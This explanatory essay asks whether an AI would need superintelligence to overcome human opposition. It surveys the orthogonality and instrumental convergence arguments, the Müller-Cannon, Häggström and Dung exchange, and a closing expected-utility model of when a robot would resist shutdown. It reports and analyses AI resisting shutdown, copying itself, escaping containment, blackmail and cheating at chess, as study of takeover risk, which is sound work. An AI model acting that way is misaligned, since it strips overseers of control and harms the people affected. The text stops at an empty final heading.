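# Does an AI need superintelligence to defeat human opposition?

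## What does it mean to say that an AI could defeat human opposition?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether an AI could act against people's wishes and win. They disagree about how capable it would have to be. Some hold that only a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one, could overcome humanity's protections, which include armies, computer security and people's ability to switch the machine off. Others think an AI with roughly human abilities could prevail if it kept working towards a goal and found people in its way, especially if many copies of it worked together.

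Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes how AI could defeat humanity with or without superintelligence. The case he calls standard draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine with "cognitive superpowers". It would redesign itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, grow rich, plan better than its opponents and invent weapons that overpower armies. Karnofsky does not dispute this, but he thinks AIs would be dangerous even if they never became much cleverer than people. They could still come to outnumber people and control more resources, and if they then coordinated against humanity, they could have the upper hand. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, adds a route that requires neither superior intelligence nor greater numbers.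 People may give power away, as when a military hands control of its drones to an AI because the AI is useful.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are trying "for some weird reason" to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. Whether an AI would ever have a reason to try is a separate question, and several terms in this dispute concern that question rather than ability.

### The basic terms

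Most writers define superintelligence as Bostrom does in his 2014 book of that name, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how much "greatly" is. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster. A machine that could match a whole research field's decade of effort in a year, in virtually any field, would be an example.

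"Human-level AI" is a vaguer term. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists several uses of it. It can mean a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a person, a system that can do whatever a given person can do (whether an average person or the best one), or a state of automation in which machines do roughly any job better and more cheaply than human workers. That last sense describes abilities far beyond any individual human's. The dispute about superintelligence depends on a more modest sense, in which a human-level AI can do roughly the cognitive work of a skilled person and not much more. Karnofsky's example is a system without a body that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

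An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Getting money could become an instrumental goal for this AI, because money would pay for research assistants and computers.

The orthogonality thesis, as formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. For example, a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it does not establish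 which goals the AIs that companies build will have, or how hard it would be to give them decent ones.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi cannot do so while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom claims that such instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, but not with all of them, since an AI whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for extra resources.

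The convergence thesis supports the claim that an AI might try to overcome human opposition, but not that it would succeed, because having a reason to resist shutdown does not make an AI able to resist it. Bostrom also expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, which is why he focuses mainly on superintelligence. Someone who thinks that less intelligent systems are dangerous has to show that they would recognise these reasons too.

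### Four outcomes

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of humanity, and he explicitly excludes subtler things such as manipulation. But much of the argument about AI and human opposition concerns smaller victories, and the word can refer to at least four different outcomes.

An AI might get past one human safeguard, for example by breaking out of a test environment or copying itself onto computers its developers do not control. It might cause mass casualties, killing a great many people while the survivors keep running the world. It might cause disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not people survive. Or it might cause human extinction.

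The ability to do one of these is weak evidence of the ability to do the next. An AI that escapes its developer's network has beaten the developer's security team, but it still has no army, no factory and perhaps no money. Carlsmith warns that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it, especially on a large scale, is "non-trivial". Mass casualties do not amount to disempowerment either. Karnofsky himself observes that civilisation went through full-scale world wars without seeming to come very close to collapse.

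Disempowerment need not involve mass killing, since people could lose control by gradually delegating it. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position with that of chimpanzees, which have survived but have no say in what happens to them, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Similarly, many competing AIs could disempower people as thoroughly as one dominant AI could. Causing human extinction would require more than controlling the important institutions, because every last group of survivors would have to die.

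Carlsmith builds these gaps into his own estimate by giving separate probabilities to three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that misaligned AIs (roughly, AIs whose objectives lead them to behave in ways their designers did not intend) will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The second is that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. The third is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Multiplying these probabilities with those of three earlier premises, he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. A reader can consistently think the trillion dollars of damage quite likely and the disempowerment far-fetched.

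The terms used to describe AI risk blur these differences. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) tie "existential risk" closely to human extinction and use "catastrophic risk" more broadly, to include very large and lasting damage short of extinction. They find no sound argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, but they accept that highly capable AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Bales and colleagues count as catastrophic any globally devastating harm and any threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. Two writers can therefore both affirm "catastrophic risk from AI" when one means a huge death toll and the other means the end of human self-government.

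Carlsmith points out that the success of an AI's bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's absolute ability. He expects a future world to have much better means of detecting and containing misbehaving AI than the world of 2021 had, some of them run by other AIs. A system that could overwhelm a poorly defended world might therefore fail in a well-defended one. This makes it awkward to speak of a single level of intelligence at which a machine "could defeat humanity", though there may be a minimum below which it could not. A strategic advantage well short of world domination may also be enough for a catastrophe.

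### Two ways of falling short

A machine can fall short of superintelligence by handling only a few domains, or by being no better than people in the domains it does handle.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, performs at a very high level but only in one domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a widely used scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates performance and generality separately. For performance, a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. For generality, a system is either narrow or general. The scheme classifies AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Genewein and colleagues do not call AlphaGo a superintelligence, nor AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure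 of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. Karnofsky's remote worker, by contrast, is general, but its performance is not unusually high.

Dividing AI systems into narrow and general hides the cases that may be most worrying. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this division treats generality as all or nothing. Their alternative, recorded in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for classifying such systems, has five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems in the middle of such a range. These systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion, but might be hopeless at everything else. They would not be superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, but they could still be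 dangerous.

Real systems are unlikely to be at human level in everything. Genewein and colleagues expect uneven profiles of ability. They note that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AI to reach the median human level on most cognitive tasks will be far above it on many of them. An AI exactly as good as a skilled person at everything is therefore a simplification. It is useful for Karnofsky's argument because it favours the sceptic, by assuming an AI that is probably less capable than a real one would be.

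It also matters whether a group of AIs can count as one superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, and they set their threshold at the performance of large groups of experts partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. By that definition, Karnofsky's huge population of human-level AIs might itself be a superintelligence, and part of the disagreement would be about words. The disagreement is substantive only if intelligence is measured for each copy separately. The question is then whether a great many AIs, none of them smarter than a skilled person, could do what people fear from a single AI that is.

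### Physical obstacles

However intelligent an AI is, it still has to act through the physical world. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, but they insist that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Four kinds of obstacle come up repeatedly.

- An AI has no body, so whatever requires hands it must do through machines or through people.
- It depends on electricity and computer chips, which people at present generate, manufacture and maintain.
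- It has an off-switch, in the sense that people can shut down the servers it runs on.
- Human beings live dispersed over the whole planet, so an attack that reaches most of them can still miss some.

None of these obstacles comes from a lack of intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* treats physical interaction with the world as something that adds to a system's generality but is not required for it, so a system could count as fully general and be unable to lift a cup. The obstacles also matter more for some of the four outcomes than for others. The dispersal of people is a serious difficulty for an AI trying to cause extinction, but it makes no difference to one trying to escape a laboratory's network. Dependence on power stations would hardly hinder a brief attack, but it would matter a great deal to machines that intended to run the world afterwards.

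### The standard argument

The idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would escape human control goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

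Müller and Cannon boil the later literature down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim, after the popular name for the moment when superintelligence arrives. The second is a short form of the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence can have more or less any goal, it may have one that puts it at odds with people. This premise matters because losing control of a superintelligence would not be very dangerous if great intelligence brought good ethics with it. Instrumental convergence is not among the premises, though Bostrom uses it to explain how even a goal as innocent as calculating pi could lead a machine to seize resources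 and remove threats to itself.

Müller and Cannon then object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises. Whether or not they are right, the argument's conclusion is only about superintelligent machines. It gives a condition under which humanity would be at risk and leaves open whether humanity could be at risk without it. Karnofsky could accept the whole argument and still hold that a large enough number of human-level AIs would be enough to put humanity at risk.

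## Does danger require general intelligence, or only skill at pursuing a given goal?

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument's two premises are both true, but only in different senses of "intelligence". If they are right, an AI able to defeat humanity could also ask whether it should, and an AI unable to ask that would be too narrow to threaten humanity's existence.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

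The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on a concept of intelligence based on human beings. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as having the same kind of intelligence as people, but more of it. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. They take it to include reflection on one's own goals, which sometimes leads people to change those goals.

The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal, whatever the goal is. This notion comes from decision theory, in which a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

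EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and finds good actions that a less intelligent agent would miss, but neither improvement changes U. An engineer could replace a U that counts chess victories with one that counts grains of sand and leave the rest of the agent as it was. If "intelligence" means only skill at estimating probabilities and finding actions, the orthogonality thesis is easy to believe.

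The argument then has one premise that a generally intelligent machine would be out of control, and another that an instrumentally intelligent machine could have any goal. It doesn't follow that the same machine would be out of control and could have any goal. A natural reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and that the machine would also have the other parts, including whatever lets it reflect on its goals.

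Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis is no longer credible. A person brought up to count sand grains could wonder whether this was a sensible way to spend a life, and stop. An intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do the same. Someone who denies this has to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or can but would not, or would reflect but never revise their goals, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

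If "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon grant, with some doubts, that a machine could be superintelligent, but they question whether it would endanger humanity. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any person already exist, and they pose no such danger. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like, and making it better at chess would not give it any.

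### Frames

On this view, the chess program cannot go beyond its frame, the set of facts and actions it treats as relevant to its problem. The term comes from the "frame problem", the old problem in AI research of specifying what a machine should consider in a given situation.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who imagined a computer told to maximise its chess performance. The computer works out that it would play better with more processors, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival, and it might decide that the safest course is to kill everyone. It is dangerous only because it can think beyond the game itself, which Müller and Cannon consider a mark of general intelligence. An adult who lets a small child win at chess does the same, having noticed that the point of the game is for both of them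 to enjoy it.

They also compare a foot soldier with a general to show a difference that the term "problem solver" obscures. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same all day. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because different facts become relevant as the battle changes. She may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

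The comparison between the foot soldier and the general is less reassuring than it may look. The foot soldier, who represents merely instrumental intelligence, is trained to overcome armed opposition, and he can be dangerous to the people in front of him without redefining the war. The general who withdraws has considered a wider range of means, but she still wants to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's last illustration is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and hugely improved version of the Go program. They list thoughts that the standard argument assumes the system could have, and thoughts that it assumes the system could not have. Some of them pair off naturally:

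| Accessible to AlphaGo+++ | Not accessible to AlphaGo+++ |
|---|---|
| Robbing a bank would pay for a bribe that wins the game. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| A system that is off cannot win at Go. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would improve the chances of success. | Dominating the world would suppress others and perhaps make them suffer. |
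| Killing all humans would improve the chances of winning. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

The inaccessible list also includes the thoughts that one is responsible for one's actions, that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon find the line between the lists arbitrary, because a system that can work out that bank robbery is relevant to Go should also be able to notice that the worth of its goal is relevant. They allow that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through wider frames, to unlimited reflection on goals, and that a designer might find a "middle way". They don't pursue this possibility, which is an important omission because a system in the middle of that continuum is what worries the people they criticise.

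### Two added assumptions

Müller and Cannon consider two further ways to rescue the argument, each of which adds an assumption.

One defense of the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence is relativism. If every goal is as good as every other, a superintelligence has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, so the thesis holds. They reply that "existential risk" would then mean only a risk by the speaker's own ethics, and nobody could discuss whether someone else's ethics was better. They say that anyone who relies on relativism should state and defend it, and that nobody has.

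The other assumption is that an AI might see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to act differently. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would threaten anyone. The last two questions treat an AI with no moral motivation as if it had no motivation at all, but AlphaGo+++ has plenty of motivation, all of it directed at Go.

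They conclude that they could be wrong somewhere and that existential risk from AI deserves investigation. They also think badly designed or badly used AI could do damage, perhaps amounting to a catastrophe, but that the damage would come from instrumental AI, not a general superintelligence. This is a large concession on whether catastrophe requires superintelligence, because they accept that a system with no general intelligence could do a great deal of harm.

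### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He writes that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes to regard all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear example.

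He then goes through the four things that a defender of the orthogonality thesis might say about a superintelligence and its goals.

1. *It could not reflect on its final goals.* He rejects this. A superintelligence outperforms people in virtually every domain, and ethical reflection is one of them.
2. *It could reflect on them but would not.* He leaves this open. A superintelligence would have to think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. People reflect on their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks that the answer may depend on how people design the AI.
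3. *It would reflect on them but never revise them.* He thinks this is nearly right, apart from some special situations.
4. *It would revise them but not act on the new ones.* He rejects this too, because an AI's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. A future self devoted to ecosystems would nearly always make far fewer, so the AI keeps its current goal. Theorists call this goal integrity and count it among the convergent instrumental goals.

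The exceptions involve other agents. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's source code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it changes its final goal for purely instrumental reasons.

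Häggström points out that "accessible" is ambiguous when applied to the thoughts on the AlphaGo+++ lists. A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts on the lists are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them. But greater intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer games won, so the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false.

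This last step is too quick, because a superintelligence would know that people who say killing everyone would be terrible are not talking about Go. Häggström sees this difficulty, which leads him to ask whether there are moral truths that do not depend on anybody's goals.

He describes three conditions under which such truths would restrain the paperclip maximiser. An objectively true morality must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it holds, most of his reasoning about goal integrity fails, because he assumes there that an agent can have a stable final goal such as paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He is sceptical about the Tall Order but does not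 claim to have refuted it, and he gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. Overall, he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at about 10 per cent.

An AI that obeyed objective morality might still be dangerous to people. If morality required maximising pleasure, an obedient superintelligence would have reason to convert human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out possibilities between the Tall Order, which implies that reflection would lead every superintelligence to a single goal, and the orthogonality thesis, which implies that reflection could leave nearly any goal in place. For example, reflection might lead an AI to one of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where it started.

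### Considering a thought and being moved by it

Müller and Cannon also defended their paper in an online discussion with readers in 2021. One reader offered a counterexample called AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent that chooses actions to maximise a reward. It would need far too much computation to build, but its definition is simple enough for people to reason about its behaviour. The reader argued that AIXI-tl is clearly superintelligent and that its goal never changes. Another participant answered that AIXI-tl cannot reason about its goals, so it cannot show that a system could reason about its goals and leave them unchanged. The philosophers' side added only that the paper already makes this point, since it notes that AIXI and similar systems have no way to revise their reward functions.

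AIXI-tl seems to be an example of what Müller and Cannon doubted was possible, an instrumental intelligence with a very wide frame. It is not confined to a domain such as chess, and it would consider any available action that affected its reward, without ever reflecting on its goal. Müller and Cannon could still reply that an agent nobody can build is weak evidence about the agents people will build. In the discussion, they did ask for an account of instrumental intelligence that fits real machines rather than the textbook theory of rational choice.

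Another reader objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals can accompany which levels of intelligence, not which ethical beliefs an agent can hold. An agent can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. The philosophers had taken the thesis to mean that an agent with a fixed goal *cannot* consider whether some outcomes are better than others, which is a far stronger claim than Bostrom's and much easier to refute.

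A thought experiment from the same discussion shows how this might work in a human mind. You wake up in a simulation that contains a Go board. You are certain that all the real people are in prison, and that they will go free if white wins but be tortured forever if black wins. The "people" around you are unconscious puppets. You would willingly bribe the puppet playing black, take care to stay alive, and seize any power that helped white. If somebody told you that bribery is dishonourable or that there is more to life than Go, you would understand and carry on. An agent that cared only about Go would think this way even if no prisoners were at stake.

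Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024) uses this distinction to defend the orthogonality thesis more fully. A superintelligence could be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and could write excellent ethics papers, without caring about doing it. In another summary of the argument, Dung compares a superintelligence's reason for keeping its goal to a footballer's. A footballer who wants their team to win has a reason to keep wanting that, because if they stopped, they might join the other side.

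People seem to revise their deepest goals. Dung has two replies to this. The first is that the final goals of human beings may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. The second is that people and AI systems may differ, so that intelligence and goals are independent in AI even if they are not in humans. The second reply seems safer, because the first implies that a person who converts to a religion or changes their politics has only changed their means of eating and breathing, which is hard to believe.

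Dung also addresses the combination Häggström left open, moral realism with moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism, against some 45 per cent for the opposite view, externalism. Dung grants a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, but he argues that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say exactly what is right and feel no pull towards doing it. They say that the professor is not making real moral judgements. Dung finds this "not comforting", because they would have to say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

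A defender of the Tall Order could insist that failing to grasp morality in the full, motivating sense is a defect of intelligence that a superintelligence would not have. Dung answers that such a machine lacks moral motivation, which the defender has not shown to be part of intelligence. This seems right to the extent that intelligence is the ability to get things done. If "intelligence" covers more than that, the dispute is partly about what the word means, and a machine that is very good at getting things done remains dangerous whatever we call it.

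### Wider means and different ends

Müller and Cannon asked why an agent that can step outside its task would not go on to question its goal. It helps to treat these as separate abilities. The chess computer widens its search for means when it starts to think about electricity, but it would revise its final goal only if it decided, for example, that chess was a waste of time.

An agent's present goal gives it a reason to consider more actions and usually a reason to avoid changing that goal. Suppose the agent has been choosing from a set of actions A and now considers a larger set B that includes all of A. The best action in B has an expected utility at least as high as the best action in A, because every action in A is still available. Apart from the time and computation required, considering more actions can therefore only help. But if the agent replaced its utility function U with another,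 its future self would pursue something else, which would normally lower expected utility as measured by U. This difference justifies the line between the two AlphaGo+++ lists. The accessible thoughts are about what would win the game, and most of the inaccessible ones could influence an agent only if it already cared about something besides winning.

The list mixes what a system that planned bribes and robberies would know with what it would care about. For example, the claim that stabbing a person hurts them is partly a plain fact, which such a system would surely know.

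Widening the means available to an AI can sometimes lead it to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions for this. The agent must expect that adopting a new goal would help it achieve the old one, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see, at least partly, what its goal is. For example, an AI might promise to reward Alice for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI would only lose by rewarding her, so Alice does not believe the promise. If the AI could visibly make itself hate breaking promises, she would believe it, and the AI would gain. An AI far stronger than everyone else has no such reason to change. One with a few strong rivals probably has some reason, and one among many equals might have to give up nearly all of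 its original goal to survive.

This complicates the view that people should fear superintelligence most. By this reasoning, a weaker AI, which depends on human goodwill, has more reason to become trustworthy than an AI that can ignore people. But the incentive works only if people can tell a real change of goal from a pretended one, because otherwise a weak AI does better by pretending.

An online essay, *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, argues that an agent pursuing any goal has to rank the things it meets on the way as better or worse, and that something like moral reasoning emerges from this ranking. The essay concedes, though, that this reasoning concerns only the steps towards the final goal, which can itself remain fixed. It offers more hope for agents with many competing goals, because conflicts between those goals might slow down any chain of decisions that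 led to radical action.

So an AI that can consider a wider range of means does not logically have to revise its ends. But the training that gives an AI a broad understanding of the world might also tend to give it decent goals. Dung discusses a similar suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may be fundamentally connected, so that a system could not easily lose the second ability without seriously damaging the first.

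Dung's evidence for the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward. Programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, with no sign that becoming more skilled led them to question the goal. But Dung cautions that perhaps only certain rewards can produce a system able to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If so, broad ability would put some constraint on goals. The video game examples can't settle whether it does, because those programs have only a narrow skill.

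### Intelligence that comes with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the constraint is strong. He holds that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". An animal's values filter its perception for relevance, so it notices food, danger and shelter and largely ignores the rest. It does not first form a neutral picture of the world and then decide what to want from it.

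Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs such filters because of the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no limit on what might happen next. An agent with a single goal and no other values would have to search all these possibilities and would never finish. Language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and in his view they absorb human values in the same process. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

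This is a good objection to AIXI-tl as a model of real machines. Any agent that people can build has to ignore nearly everything, and it has to learn what to ignore. But a sense of relevance need not be a sense of right and wrong. An experienced burglar, for example, sees at once which window is easiest to break into. A model that learned what is relevant from human writing also learned about burglary, fraud and war, because people have written a great deal about them.

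Heylighen himself concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might dig up incriminating material about the user's boss and use it for blackmail, and he says developers need to build guardrails against such behavior. If harmful intermediate steps were as improbable as his paperclip example suggests, developers would have little need for these guardrails. The fact that models have cheated at chess when they were losing also weakens his case.

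He also argues that an AI could never carry out a goal like "eliminate all obstacles", because the list of possible obstacles, from termites to meteorites, has no end. The list is indeed endless, but an AI only needs to notice the obstacles it encounters.

Heylighen separately argues that an AI would have no motive to keep itself running. Living things must keep themselves going or die, and natural selection gave them a drive to do so. An AI has no such drive, he argues, so it would do nothing to prevent a power failure and would just stop if one happened. He is probably right that nothing in AI corresponds to hunger. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on such a drive, because an agent could try to stay on simply to achieve its goal.

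Language models' understanding of morality is less disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with a standard example of a system that learned the wrong goal, an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests. Any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. The paper also reports an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that models with this kind of understanding are much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. That is a claim about behaviour, so it is better evidence than a model's ability to discuss ethics. As the paper observes, an AI that meant to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us.

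*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), by contrast, rejects the "intelligence-completeness thesis", its name for the idea that enough intelligence would bring wisdom about ends. It argues partly that the thesis contradicts orthogonality, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts orthogonality. Its empirical argument is more useful. Language models are far more capable than they were three years ago, yet each generation has continued to flatter users, give unfaithful accounts of its own reasoning and use tools unsafely. These faults are a long way from a wish to dominate the world, but they suggest that greater ability has not so far brought good conduct automatically.

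### What an agent has to represent

To overcome people who oppose it, an AI would need a much broader model of the world than a Go program has. A Go program only chooses among the points on a board. However well it plays, none of its moves can reach a power switch, and it has no internal representation of one.

The AI would need to take into account facts and actions that affect its goal but aren't part of its task. The bribe in the AlphaGo+++ example requires some knowledge of money and of what opponents will do for it. The AI would also need to represent its own off-switch. This requires little of a "self", a notion that Müller and Cannon call especially problematic for an AI. The system has to register that a certain program runs on certain computers, and that the goal will fail if somebody turns them off. This is the same sort of fact as a factory's dependence on its generator.

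An AI that expected opposition from its overseers would have to model which of them could stop it, what they know, and what would make them act. Müller and Cannon suspect that this would require an understanding of intentions and even of ethical reflection, and they may well be right. But the AI would need that understanding to predict people, and could have it without being ethical itself, just as a confidence trickster can know what a promise means to his victim without being honest.

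An AI might not need general intelligence to overcome familiar obstacles. Heylighen describes how a bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls, without any idea of what food is. A system whose training repeatedly punished being switched off could similarly acquire a habit of avoiding it. Such habits would probably fail against people who changed their methods. A system can also do damage without representing any opposition, if somebody has put it in charge of something important and designed it badly. Müller and Cannon's concession covers that case.

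This requires broad knowledge, which AlphaGo lacks, but not superhuman performance in any domain or an opinion about which goals are worth having. Language models have a good deal of that knowledge because the human writing they learn from is full of references to computers, switches and supervisors. But a model that can describe its overseers may have no way to get past them, and may have no reason to try.

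## When does an ordinary goal give an AI reason to overcome opposition?

An AI that knows it can be turned off still needs a reason to prevent that. Omohundro (2008) imagined a chess-playing robot that has such a reason, because it cannot play while it is off. He wrote that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

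Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He says that if engineers put up barriers to stop such a system from rewriting its own code, it will treat them as problems to solve. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a chess-playing robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and that it would gain from having copies of itself in several places, because losing any one would then matter less.

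The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead.

Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence is more careful. He claims that staying in operation, gaining resources and similar aims would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about that inference.

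### What it costs to resist

Suppose that finishing the coffee errand is worth 1 to the robot and that not finishing is worth 0. If the robot ignores its off-switch, people will turn it off before it finishes with probability s, so its expected utility is 1 − s. It could instead resist, for example by locking the door behind it. Resisting uses up time and effort worth c, and it works with probability q. If it fails, people switch the robot off and it gets 0. The expected utility of resisting is therefore q(1 − c), and the robot resists only if

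q(1 − c) > 1 − s

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.3 and the cost of resisting is 0.05. Then q has to be above 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. A robot that would win two out of three such contests does better to continue its errand and risk being shut down. If the chance of shutdown is only 0.01, q would have to be above 0.99/0.95, which is more than 1, so resistance isn't worthwhile at any level of ability. The same is true whenever the cost of resisting is at least as large as the chance of shutdown.

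So the robot's reason to resist depends on its ability to succeed. With a 0.3 chance of shutdown, it obeys if q is 0.5 and resists if q is 0.9, though it values coffee equally in both cases. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goal would behave. But q is the robot's chance of success against the particular people guarding the switch. It is higher if the guards are careless or the robot is more intelligent, so the inequality doesn't require superintelligence.

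The model is crude because it gives the robot only two options, when a real system might also ask for more time or hide what it was doing. It also treats s as fixed, although people can lower it by making clear that they will let the robot finish. When shutdown is certain, any chance of success is enough to make resistance worthwhile, which is one reason even a weak AI might resist.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

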